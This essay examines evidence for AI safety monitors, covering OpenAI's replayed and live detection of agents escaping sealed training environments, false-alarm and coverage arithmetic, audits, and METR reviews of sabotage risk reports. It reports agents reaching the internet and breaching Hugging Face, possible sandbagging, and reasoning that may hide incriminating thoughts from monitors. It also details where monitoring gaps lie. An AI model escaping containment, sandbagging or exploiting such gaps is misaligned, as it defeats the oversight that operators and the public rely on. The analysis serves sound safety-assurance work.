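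It would also help to know which escape OpenAI counted from. In the timeline it published in August, agents reached the internet on 26 May, during a training run, and again on 8 July, after engineers had rebuilt the service that the agents exploited. The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July. An alert half an hour after the 8 July escape would have come nearly two days before the breach, if not earlier, so "more than 30 hours" would be oddly low. OpenAI may have counted from a later step, in which case a reviewer should ask how the monitor scored the earlier ones.

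My main reservation about this replay, if a reviewer were to put it in writing, would be hindsight.

In August OpenAI wrote that, while reviewing past training and evaluation records, it had used "the hindsight of our investigation" to improve its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI doesn't say whether it made the same improvements to the monitors it later ran on the replayed incident. If it did, the engineers tested those monitors on an incident they had already used to improve them, and the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

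Two further replays would separate the effects. OpenAI could run the monitor it was already using on its coding agents in June, unchanged, over the July records. If that monitor raised an early alert, extending coverage to the evaluations would have been enough. OpenAI could also run the current monitor over an incident its engineers had not studied, to test whether the improvements carry over to new behaviour. Diario TI notes that the existing replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation.

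A replay of one incident also does not measure the false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alert on every session would have passed with an even shorter detection time. The reviewer should ask how many other alerts the same monitor, with the same settings, would have raised that day, because staff would have had to notice this one among them.

OpenAI also tested another safeguard, its auto-review system, on the incident's records. In this system, a second model checks any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. The blog post says auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of the dangerous actions, which could be any share of them. The technical report is more specific, saying that in preliminary experiments the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. Customers could already use auto-review, so hindsight may be less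 of a problem here, though OpenAI doesn't specify which version it ran.

### The live detection in September

The September DNS incident is better evidence in several ways. Nobody staged it, and the monitors had to detect it before its outcome was known. They flagged the model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today notes that the training run was still under way at the time. The alert therefore reached someone while the run could still be stopped, which no replay can demonstrate.

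According to The Tribune, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days before resuming on 1 October. If the pause began on the day of the incident, the incident happened on Sunday 20 September, and the three-minute response is some evidence that the weekend roster works.

A single detection shows that the monitor was operating on that run, but it is much weaker evidence of the monitor's detection rate. Suppose a reviewer thinks the monitor is equally likely to have a detection rate of 95% or 50%. After one detection, the reviewer's belief in the 95% rate should rise from 50% to about 66%. By the zero-miss formula, one detection rules out only miss rates above 95%.

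Even this is generous, because the formula works only if someone would have counted a miss. OpenAI knows about the September escape at least partly because the monitors flagged it. If three other models had escaped unnoticed that month, the published record could look the same. OpenAI could check for missed escapes by searching its network logs for every outside connection from a sealed environment and comparing the results with its alerts.

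The 15 minutes is also a single measurement of a delay that varies. NDTV Profit reports that, for advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic, the model-based reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. An agent that escapes early in a long turn could therefore go unchecked for longer than one that escapes near the end. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With that limit, an escape could still wait up to 30 minutes for a check, so a safety case should use 30 minutes plus the time needed for scoring and investigation.

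OpenAI also had good reason to be watching for this kind of incident. It used a different route, through DNS, but the July attack had also centred on unapproved internet access, and the company had spent the weeks in between strengthening its monitoring. The success therefore supports a claim about escapes from sealed environments much more than one about an agent that quietly sabotages the code it is writing. OpenAI would need other tests to support the second claim.

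Sampling can reveal some of what the monitors miss, but slowly. If each event that OpenAI's probes miss has an independent 5% chance of entering the random sample sent to the next layer, the probes must miss 59 events before there is a 95% chance that the next layer receives at least one. Advanced training runs skip the probes, so this sample could not have caught a miss in a run like the one in September.

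## When a stated threshold supports a safety claim

If the agent service's detector caught 59 varied planted events in a row, the company could claim with some confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of harmful sessions. A reviewer would still have to decide whether that miss rate is safe enough. The company's documents contain several numbers that people might call thresholds, but none of them is a level of risk at which the company would stop the service.

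### Numbers that share a name

The alarm threshold of 0.8 is a software setting. The 95% detection rate describes performance, and it becomes a threshold once the company treats it as a minimum. The 30 minutes is a deadline for the staff on duty. An acceptance threshold is the highest level of risk at which the company may run the service. Suppose the managers decide that, on average, no more than 0.1 harmful sessions a day (one in ten days) may get past the detector and the staff. With two harmful sessions a day and 95% detection, the detector misses an average of 0.1 a day, so the service just meets the threshold if staff stop every harmful session the detector catches.

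| Number | What it settles | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold: a score of 0.8 | Which sessions raise an alert | The detector catches 80% of harmful sessions |
| Minimum detection rate: 95% | How much the detector has to catch | 95% of alerts are real |
| Response deadline: 30 minutes | How soon a person has to respond to an alert | No harmful session lasts longer than 30 minutes |
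| Acceptance threshold: 0.1 uncaught sessions a day | Whether the company may run the service | The service meets this level |

On its own, the alarm threshold of 0.8 doesn't indicate how well the detector performs. An engineer could rescale the scores so that the same sessions raised alerts at 0.3, and the detector would be no better or worse. The threshold is the easiest figure to misread because it looks like a percentage.

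AI companies also set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A system that reaches High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A capability threshold determines when a company must show that its safeguards are adequate, but reaching it is no evidence that they are. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring requirement to everything they do with tools. The threshold produced a requirement, as intended, but evidence that the monitors then ran would have to come from operating records.

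### What has to stand behind the number

The 95% depends on several things, starting with the definition of "harmful". Suppose the company tests the detector on 100 recordings. The agent did damage in 60 of them, and the detector flags 57 of those. In the other 40, the agent tried to do damage and failed, and the detector flags 21. An engineer who counts only damage as harmful would report a detection rate of 95%, while one who also counts failed attempts would report 78% from the same test.

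Even with an agreed definition, the error rates have to be measured at the threshold in use. Suppose the detector catches 95% of harmful sessions at a threshold of 0.7 but only 82% at 0.8, with false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1% respectively. A test report could accurately cite the 95% catch rate and the 0.1% false-alarm rate, even though no single threshold achieves both. At 0.8, the service would miss 0.36 harmful sessions a day, more than three times what the managers accept.

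A measured rate also has a margin of error. If the detector caught 95 of 100 recorded attacks, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 89% to 98%. The service might miss from 0.03 to 0.23 harmful sessions a day, so we can't tell from the test whether it meets the limit of 0.1. The company could run a larger test, or require the bottom of the interval, rather than the measured rate, to reach 95%.

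All of this assumes that live sessions resemble the recordings. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) examines what happens when they don't, using LiDAR, a sensor that maps a vehicle's surroundings with laser pulses. Several separately trained networks detect objects, and two indicators computed from their outputs measure how uncertain each detection is. The researchers choose an uncertainty threshold on data recorded in one condition, then apply the same threshold to data from another. The performance target applies in the new condition if the data show that the error rate stays within the limit there, and doesn't apply if they show that it exceeds the limit. There may also be too few data to show either.

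The study presents two recorded scenes. In each, the transferred threshold accepts a wrong detection that a threshold chosen for the new condition would have rejected. The researchers picked the scenes to show this error, so they show that it happens, but not how often.

*When and How Severely* (2026) tests how much sensor noise AI driving planners can tolerate. A single limit for all conditions, a noise level of 50, was needlessly strict in four of the six driving scenarios, so the study gives each scenario its own limit, with a 95% confidence interval. In those four scenarios, the single limit reduced usefulness but not safety. For a monitor, a threshold that suits the average session can just as easily be too lax for one group of sessions.

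This could happen to the agent service when it gains new customers. Suppose a fifth of its sessions now come from customers who use agents to clear out old files. The detector learned to treat deleting many files as suspicious, so it flags 4.6% of these harmless sessions, compared with 0.1% of other customers' harmless sessions. The overall false-alarm rate rises to 1%, even though the detector and its threshold have not changed.

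### What a 1% false-alarm rate does to the staff

A false-alarm rate of 1% still sounds low. Of 20,000 sessions a day, 2 are harmful and 19,998 are harmless, so the number of alerts is

(0.95 × 2) + (false-alarm rate × 19,998).

At the documented rate of 0.1%, that makes 1.9 real alerts and 20 false ones. At 1%, there are still 1.9 real alerts, but 200 false ones. Suppose also that the staff can review 50 alerts a day and pick 50 at random when there are more.

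| | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 22 | 202 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 1% |
| Share of alerts that staff review | 100% | 25% |
| Effective detection rate | 95% | 24% |
| Harmful sessions that get past, per day | 0.1 | 1.5 |

In the second column, the detector still flags 95% of harmful sessions, and a test of the detector alone would confirm this. But false alarms create so many alerts that staff open only a quarter of them, and so find only about 24% of the harmful sessions. The resulting risk is 15 times the acceptance threshold, although the safety case may treat the false-alarm rate as merely a matter of convenience.

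Picking alerts at random works poorly, and most teams would review the highest-scoring ones first. If the top 50 included 80% of the real alerts, effective detection would be 76%. But reviewing only the top 50 each day has the same effect as raising the alarm threshold until only 50 alerts remain. The documents would still list the threshold as 0.8, while the score a session needs before a person reviews it would be higher and would change daily.

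Whether staff can meet the response deadline also depends on the false-alarm rate. If a review takes ten minutes, 22 alerts spread over a day give the person on duty about nine minutes of work an hour, while 202 alerts give them 84. One person can't keep up with that, however conscientious, so the queue grows all day and the 30-minute deadline becomes impossible to meet. Two people could keep pace on average, but they would be busy 70% of the time and would fall behind whenever several alerts arrived together.

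### Why that level, and what happens below it

Nothing so far justifies a minimum of 95% rather than 90% or 99.9%. At two harmful sessions a day, 95% detection misses about 37 a year. That may be tolerable if a harmful session usually means a few lost files that the company can restore from backup, but it would be much harder to defend if each one exposed a customer's bank account. The number missed also depends on how many attacks there are. If harmful sessions rose from 2 a day to 20, a detector that still caught 95% would miss one a day, ten times what the managers accept. A minimum detection rate therefore cannot serve as an acceptance threshold unless somebody also limits, or at least tracks, the number of attacks.

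Averages can also hide severity. *When and How Severely* sorts driving errors into six bands and sets a separate limit on the share that fall into the two most serious ones. Two kinds of disturbance can push a vehicle off its path by the same average distance and still get different safety ratings, because one causes many trivial errors and the other a few dangerous ones. Similarly, if a detector misses 5% of harmful sessions, those sessions could be a random 5% or every attempt to use a stolen password.

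A threshold also needs a stated consequence for missing it. Suppose the threshold is 95% and a monthly test finds that the agent service's detector now catches 91% of harmful sessions. If the documents don't say what happens below 95%, an engineer will probably open a ticket and the service will keep running, letting through 0.18 harmful sessions a day. A rule that agents lose access to stored passwords until the detector passes again would make the 95% a threshold in practice, and would give somebody a reason to fix the detector quickly.

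Finally, the detector has to be running at the stated threshold. A company could define harm carefully, test on representative sessions, justify its 95% and write a strict rule for failure, but this work would not apply to the running detector if somebody had since changed its threshold to 0.98. Storing the current threshold and software version with every score would let a reviewer check the setting for any past day. At the agent service, the detector is off, so both of the day's harmful sessions get through. The risk is 20 times the acceptance threshold, although none of the numbers in the documents have changed.

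### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to connect thresholds to their safety cases through safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator consists of a value that engineers measure while the product is in use, a threshold for that value, and the claim in the safety case that fails if the value crosses the threshold. Denney and Pai's indicators are similar.

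Unlike ordinary business statistics, these indicators are each linked to a safety claim. For example, the company claims that the detector scores every session, so the share of sessions without a score is a test of that claim. The number of sessions the agent service handles each day is useful to its managers, but no safety claim fails if that number falls.

Under UL 4600, crossing the threshold means that the claim is false, but staying within it doesn't mean that the claim is true. Suppose the agent service claims that a person intervenes promptly in harmful sessions, and its indicator is that no more than 2% of each week's alerts wait longer than 30 minutes. If 5% wait longer, the claim is false. But with the detector off there are no alerts, so the indicator would stay within its threshold every week even though nobody intervened. The company could detect this by adding an indicator that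 requires a minimum number of sessions to be scored each day, and by treating a missing value as a violation.

A lagging indicator, such as the number of custom complaints about deleted files, measures harm that has already happened, while a leading indicator, such as the number of unscored sessions, can show a problem before it harms anyone. UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It strongly recommends checking the predictions of leading indicators against later accidents and adjusting them, and it requires engineers to record which version of the system each measurement came from.

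Ratiu and colleagues suggest that after a violation, a company can correct the safety case, repair the system or restrict how people use it. For vehicles, restrictions range from lower speeds to excluded areas to grounding the whole fleet. They concede that a response may come too late, and that perhaps no set of indicators is enough for a complex system in a changing environment. They therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by checking for losses that occurred when no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. For the agent service, this check would still rely on customers to notice losses and report them. If a customer reported a wiped folder on a day when every indicator looked normal, the company would know that it was measuring the wrong things or measuring them badly.

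A month of good results is harder to interpret than a month of bad ones. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that sustained good performance can raise confidence in a non-numerical argument only indirectly, through periodic reviews or expert judgement. Numerical methods can model the effect explicitly. How much a month without alerts raises confidence should depend on evidence that the monitor was running.

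A large safety case may contain hundreds of claims, and a company cannot attach an indicator to each. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose which claims get one. Safety experts give every bottom-level claim two scores from 0 to 1, for how far they accept it and how much information they have to support that decision. A formula converts the scores into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a tolerance, engineers look for reasons to doubt the claim and try to answer each with evidence. They define an indicator when only data from real use could settle a doubt.

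The paper's example is a car that steers itself through roadworks. It tolerates an uncertainty of up to 0.2, and three of the five bottom-level claims exceed that. One of them is that engineers have properly defined the variables controlling steering and speed. The experts neither accepted nor rejected this claim (0.5) and had little information about it (0.4), which gives an uncertainty of 0.6. Resolving this uncertainty required field data and two indicators, one for the upper limit of the control values and one for the lower limit.

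For bottom-level claims, the acceptance terms in the formula cancel, so uncertainty is 1 minus the mark for information. The method therefore flags claims that experts know little about, which is sensible, but it can miss a claim that they know to be false. The agent service's reviewer would give "the detector is running" a 0 for acceptance and a 1 for information. The uncertainty would be 0, which is within the tolerance, so the claim wouldn't qualify for further work. A company using the method should also set a limit on disbelief. The tolerance of 0.2 is itself a threshold that needs a justification, and Laxman and colleagues leave the choice to an expert, based on how critical the function is.

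### What OpenAI's 30 minutes rest on

In an August 2026 post, OpenAI set a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert and gave staff another 30 minutes to disprove a critical alert or pause the activity. It didn't explain in the post whether it chose 30 minutes based on how fast harm unfolds or how fast people can work. The July attack gives some support for the 30-minute figure, because in OpenAI's later replay the first alert came more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI published that replay two months after it announced the deadlines, but it may already have known the timeline when it chose them.

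Other harms are much faster. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds issues 360 in an hour, and a single command can delete a directory. For that kind of harm, a safety case would have to rely on something that acts before the command runs, such as a restriction on the agent's permissions. Whether 30 minutes is short enough therefore depends on the claim, even within the same document.

The target for issuing alerts is also not fully defined, because "within 30 minutes" could apply to every alert or to most of them. If nine alerts in ten arrived in time and the tenth took five hours, readers could disagree about whether OpenAI had met its aim. A reviewer would want a percentile, such as 99% of alerts within 30 minutes, and the longest delay so far.

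The rule for critical alerts has a clearer consequence, which is well chosen because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the rule had been in force on 27 June and that day's alert had counted as critical, the on-call staff could have let the evaluation continue only by showing that the alert was false, which it wasn't.

How much the rule would disrupt work depends on the false-alarm rate, which the August post doesn't give. Suppose the monitors raised 20 critical alerts a week, 19 of them false, and staff could disprove 15 of those within half an hour. The other four false alerts would each stop a training run or evaluation unnecessarily. Researchers who lost four runs a week would soon ask for a higher alarm threshold or a looser standard for disproving alerts. An outsider cannot tell how well the deadline would hold up against such requests without knowing how often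 false alarms would stop work.

The only figure in the post that resembles a performance measure is the computing power used for monitoring, which is roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. This suggests that OpenAI takes the work seriously, but it doesn't measure coverage, since a monitor can use a lot of computing power and still miss things.

### The November proposal for shared thresholds

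On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability.

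The suggested measure comes from an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has never seen and, at each step, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

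log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first. Lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 at the point where OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these.

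Perplexity is fairly well defined within one company. OpenAI computes it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Comparing it between companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft has shown that such a comparison is possible. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as reporting 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's data and the same tokens. Suleyman calls this access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggests that other laboratories may need to measure bits per byte instead.

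A more serious doubt is whether perplexity tracks danger. It is measured after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect later training. thezvi notes that the scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later models could do far more. A limit on perplexity would not have slowed that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem in a list of weaknesses quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. He writes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity, and that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. He proposes using it together with other measurements.

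There is also no reason yet to choose any particular level. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit of 0.70 would therefore rest on extrapolation from a few past jumps. It could still be prudent, but nobody could use it to work out how much risk remained at 0.71.

The proposal gives the least detail about what happens at the threshold. Pachocki would have companies stop at a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that he mentions a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example. It also relays a Reuters report that he specifies neither the milestone nor who would verify it. *OpenAI's chief scientist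 proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) adds that he set no initial limit and no date. The later post by Altman and Brockman left most of this open. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

Monitorability is a reasonable criterion for the first threshold, but it describes only what a monitor could detect. A company might show in a laboratory that its model is easy to monitor, pass the threshold, and run the model with the monitor switched off. The agent service could do the same with its recordings and its 95% figure. If the industry adopts such a standard, it should require both the laboratory result and evidence from the live system, including operating records and planted events.

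### The case for provisional numbers

Altman calls the November proposal a high-level idea and says that "the details will matter a lot". He could reasonably reply to the objections above that every threshold starts as a guess. If companies wait until they can fully justify a number, they may have none for years. A rough number would give everybody something to measure against and improve. thezvi similarly argues that perplexity scores need not be comparable between companies at first, because changes within one company's models are already informative.

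OpenAI's deadlines show that a rough number can be useful. They let outsiders ask whether the company took too long to stop its misbehaving training run in September, even though it had never explained why the limit was 30 minutes and not 20 or 45.

A provisional threshold supports a safety claim only if a company can fail to meet it. The threshold needs a number, someone who measures against it, and a record of earlier versions, so that a company with a detection rate of 91% cannot pass by lowering the minimum to 90%. The August deadlines include numbers, but the November proposal doesn't yet, so no company could currently violate it.

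A threshold can also make failure visible without making the system safe. A reviewer can accept a provisional minimum of 95% as a commitment without counting it as evidence of safety, and wait for measurements before relying on the detector. Even so, an arbitrary number might have prevented most of the agent service's trouble. If the company had decided to page an engineer whenever the detector scored fewer than 15,000 sessions in a day, even if only because that number sounded about right, the first full day without the detector would have triggered the page.

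## What audits and outside reviews check

The company that runs the agent service might respond to the reviewer with an auditor's report on its safeguards, which auditors call controls. An auditor can give an opinion that a control was suitably designed as of a certain date, or that it operated effectively over a period. Either kind of report can be accurate while the company's detector is off.

### Design on a date, operation over a period

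ISAE 3402 is the international standard for auditing service companies, such as payroll processors, whose mistakes could end up in their customers' financial accounts. SOC 2 is an American scheme for reports on security, availability and the handling of data. Both have two types of report.

For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks whether the company's description of its system matches the system on a given date, and judges whether the controls would meet their objectives if they worked. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually six to twelve months, and lists the tests and their results.

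Suppose somebody disabled the detector on 1 October.

| Report | Likely opinion on the detector |
|---|---|
| Type 1, dated 30 September | Suitably designed |
| Type 1, dated 31 December | Description inaccurate, if the auditor looks at the live settings |
| Type 2, January to September | Operated effectively |
| Type 2, January to December | Did not operate for 92 days, so probably a qualified opinion |

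The January-to-September report is accurate, but the detector stopped the day after the period it covers, so a customer who reads the report in December won't learn of the failure from it. Companies often cover such a gap with a bridge letter, in which managers state that nothing important has changed since the period ended, but the auditor doesn't test that statement.

In an audit, "operated effectively" means that the control worked as the company described it. If the company says only that the detector scores every session, the auditor looks for scores, and a detector could pass without catching anything. The auditor could give an opinion on the 95% detection rate only if the company included the rate in its description of the control and the auditor had a way to test it, such as planted events.

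### What a sample can miss

The agent service handles about 7.3 million sessions a year, so the auditor will probably examine a sample. For a control that runs every day, auditors often pick about 25 days. If the detector was off for 92 days of the year, the chance that 25 random days would all fall outside the outage is about one in 2,000. For a three-day outage, the chance is 81%. A clean Type 2 report is therefore good evidence that there was no long outage, but the sample would probably miss a short one.

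The list the auditor samples from also matters. Suppose the auditor takes 25 alerts from the year's log and checks that a person responded to each within 30 minutes. All 25 could pass, because every alert in the log dates from before October, when the detector stopped raising them. If the auditor instead picked 25 sessions from the billing records and looked for their scores, about six would have none.

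Auditors sometimes test an automated control only once, reasoning that software behaves the same way every time unless somebody changes it. They then test the company's rules for approving changes. This approach would work for the detector only if disabling it required an approval or left a record. On Guam, the FAA's staff agreed to restrict the altitude warning, and nobody wrote the agreement down.

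Readers of an audit report also need to know which controls it covers. OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support its information security and privacy programme, which protects model weights, training data and customer data. An auditor could give that programme a clean opinion without examining the monitors that watch for misbehaving agents. OpenAI may have included those monitors in the evaluations, but a safety case that cites the evaluations would have to show that they were included.

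### The independent safety assessor

An auditor starts from controls that the company has chosen to describe. In industries such as rail and defence, an independent safety assessor starts from the safety case and asks whether it shows that the system is safe. Under the ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), from a group of British engineering bodies, the assessor decides how many strands of the argument to examine and how deeply to examine each. When reviewing a test, the assessor may do a light check of whether the results are plausible, or a rigorous check of whether the test applies to the claim, what it covered and how the engineers carried it out.

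The level of rigour a review needs depends on how likely the safety case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. The risk claimed in the safety case can't be used to set that level, because a safety case with a major error may claim a very low risk. For the agent service, an assessor who relied on the claimed 0.1 uncaught harmful sessions a day might choose a light check and never open the settings page.

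To check the claim that the detector catches 95% of harmful sessions, the assessor would read the test report, identify the version tested, and then look at the version and settings now in use, which would show that the detector is disabled. Assessors in many industries also witness tests instead of relying on the write-up. The assessor could choose when to plant a test event, check that the alert arrives, and confirm that nobody changed the settings beforehand.

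If a fault remains when the assessor reports, the report should list it as an open condition. A useful entry might read, "The detector has been disabled since 1 October, so the claim of 95% detection has no support. Closing this condition requires 30 days of scores matched to billing records, and a witnessed test. The head of security is responsible." Any approval then depends on evidence that somebody still has to produce, and the company also needs to decide what it can claim in the meantime.

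Under the ISA Working Group's guidance, the client may comment on the assessor's report but may not veto it or require changes. However, formal independence does not guarantee a proper review. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, had signed off the manufacturer's reports without reading them.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has reviewed three sets of arguments in which Anthropic concludes that the risk from its models is low. For the pilot, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted risk report and an internal critique of it, and answered questions in writing and on calls. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or deny. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during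 training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this.

That comes close to asking whether a monitor was on. METR could not publish the answers. It arranged to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen what their employer had written, but it had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR also asked Anthropic how it knew its monitors were accurate, and Anthropic sent evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of recorded misbehaviour, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided the recordings didn't resemble what the monitors were meant to detect, and it ran no test. The claim of accuracy therefore rested on Anthropic's evidence, which METR read but did not reproduce.

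Anthropic first described the training pressure on its model's written reasoning as negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which matters for any monitor that reads that reasoning.

In the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued in part that its security and monitoring would make ambitious harmful actions very difficult. Anthropic gave METR the five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the claim but found significant problems in the reasoning behind it. The review does not describe any test of the monitors, but METR's *Featured Research* page lists a separate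 red-teaming exercise on them from later that month.

METR recommended raising the coverage of monitoring for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. If a monitor reads a random 10% of sessions and flags 95% of the harmful ones it reads, it catches 9.5% of all harmful sessions. If a model acts harmfully in 20 sessions, the monitor has an 86% chance of flagging at least one. Coverage of 10% can therefore reveal that a model tends to act harmfully, but it will usually miss any particular harmful act. It supports claims about the model's tendencies much better than claims that someone will stop a given harmful act.

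METR also learned privately that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of training environments. Anthropic had people do a basic check of those environments, which reassured METR considerably. Gaps of this size rarely appear in a public summary, and a reviewer may learn of them only by asking.

The latest of the three reviews concerns the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Monitoring in this case meant tracking how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the company's published summary generally consistent with what it had sent METR in correspondence, which is a comparison between two accounts from the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own evaluations and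 on months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

The agent service could have passed reviews like these while its detector was off, if its written answers sounded confident and nobody asked for the detector's scores from the past week.

### Two reviews at OpenAI

During some training, OpenAI accidentally let the AI models that grade answers read the written reasoning of the model they were grading. It investigated and concluded that this had probably not made the affected models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly supports that conclusion. The reviewer saw an early draft of OpenAI's report and discussed it with OpenAI's staff, who added answers to the most important questions, but he describes no experiments of his own.

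OpenAI withheld the scale of the training because it is commercially sensitive. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the training was enormous, 1.5% of it might be enough to teach a model not to mention certain things. The reviewer considered the scale of the training the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post.

He describes three ways of treating information a company leaves out. A reader can assume it would support the company, set aside whatever the company hasn't defended, or suspect the company of choosing its evidence to persuade. OpenAI's post looked very reasonable on the most generous reading and "absolutely not convincing" on the most suspicious. An outside review is much easier to use if the reviewer says, as he did, how much of the conclusion depends on trust.

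After the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved or take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure.

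The agreed scope excluded assessing how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and checking the claims in the company's own report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a shorter post, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they didn't see that report before its publication. An author therefore can't cite their investigation of the incident as confirmation that OpenAI's new monitors would have caught the attack.

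OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of its own choosing, then added a much larger set after the researchers pointed out gaps. Within the scope of the investigation, the researchers then checked how complete the collection was, using the kind of test an auditor would recognise. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

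### Described, implemented or shown to work

Laws on advanced AI differ in what they require of a company beyond describing its safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they are following it. A developer must therefore operate the safeguards its framework promises, but the law holds it only to what it wrote. If the agent service came under this law and its framework promised to score every session, it would be in breach today. It probably wouldn't be if the framework promised only to "consider monitoring where appropriate". SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so an official might learn of a breach only from an incident or an employee.

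Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to implementing appropriate safety mitigations that are robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Because this requirement concerns how mitigations perform, a disabled monitor can't meet it. The code also provides for independent evaluators, but they mainly test models, and those tests don't show whether a monitor was running at a given time.

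OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to address both the California law and the EU code. In it, the company commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If the justification relies on a monitor, the monitor's failure is an obvious condition to list. An outside auditor could ask to see the list and ask who would notice if one of the conditions occurred.

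Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent audits from 2028. How much they reveal about monitoring will depend on what auditors must confirm. An auditor who confirms only that a developer has a suitable framework has produced something like a Type 1 report. To confirm that the developer followed the framework all year, the auditor would need operating records and a way to sample them. Even then, the audit would establish a detection rate only if the framework included one.

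### Secrecy and confidential inspection

Developers reasonably object that publishing details of their safeguards helps attackers. Someone who knew that the agent service's detector alerts only above 0.8, or that one interface bypasses it, could plan around it. The same details also help competitors, and the two reasons for secrecy are easy to confuse. Anthropic made five redactions in its report on Opus 4.6, and said that four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR read all five passages and thought that publishing them would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

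Neither reason prevents an auditor from inspecting a monitor in confidence. The auditor could then publish a summary: "We looked for a monitor score for every session from January to March and found no scores for 11 days. We planted 59 events, and the monitor flagged 58." This would inform customers that the monitor was off for 11 days while giving attackers almost no help in avoiding it. If a gap is still open, the auditor can tell the company at once and publish after the company fixes it, as security researchers do with software flaws.

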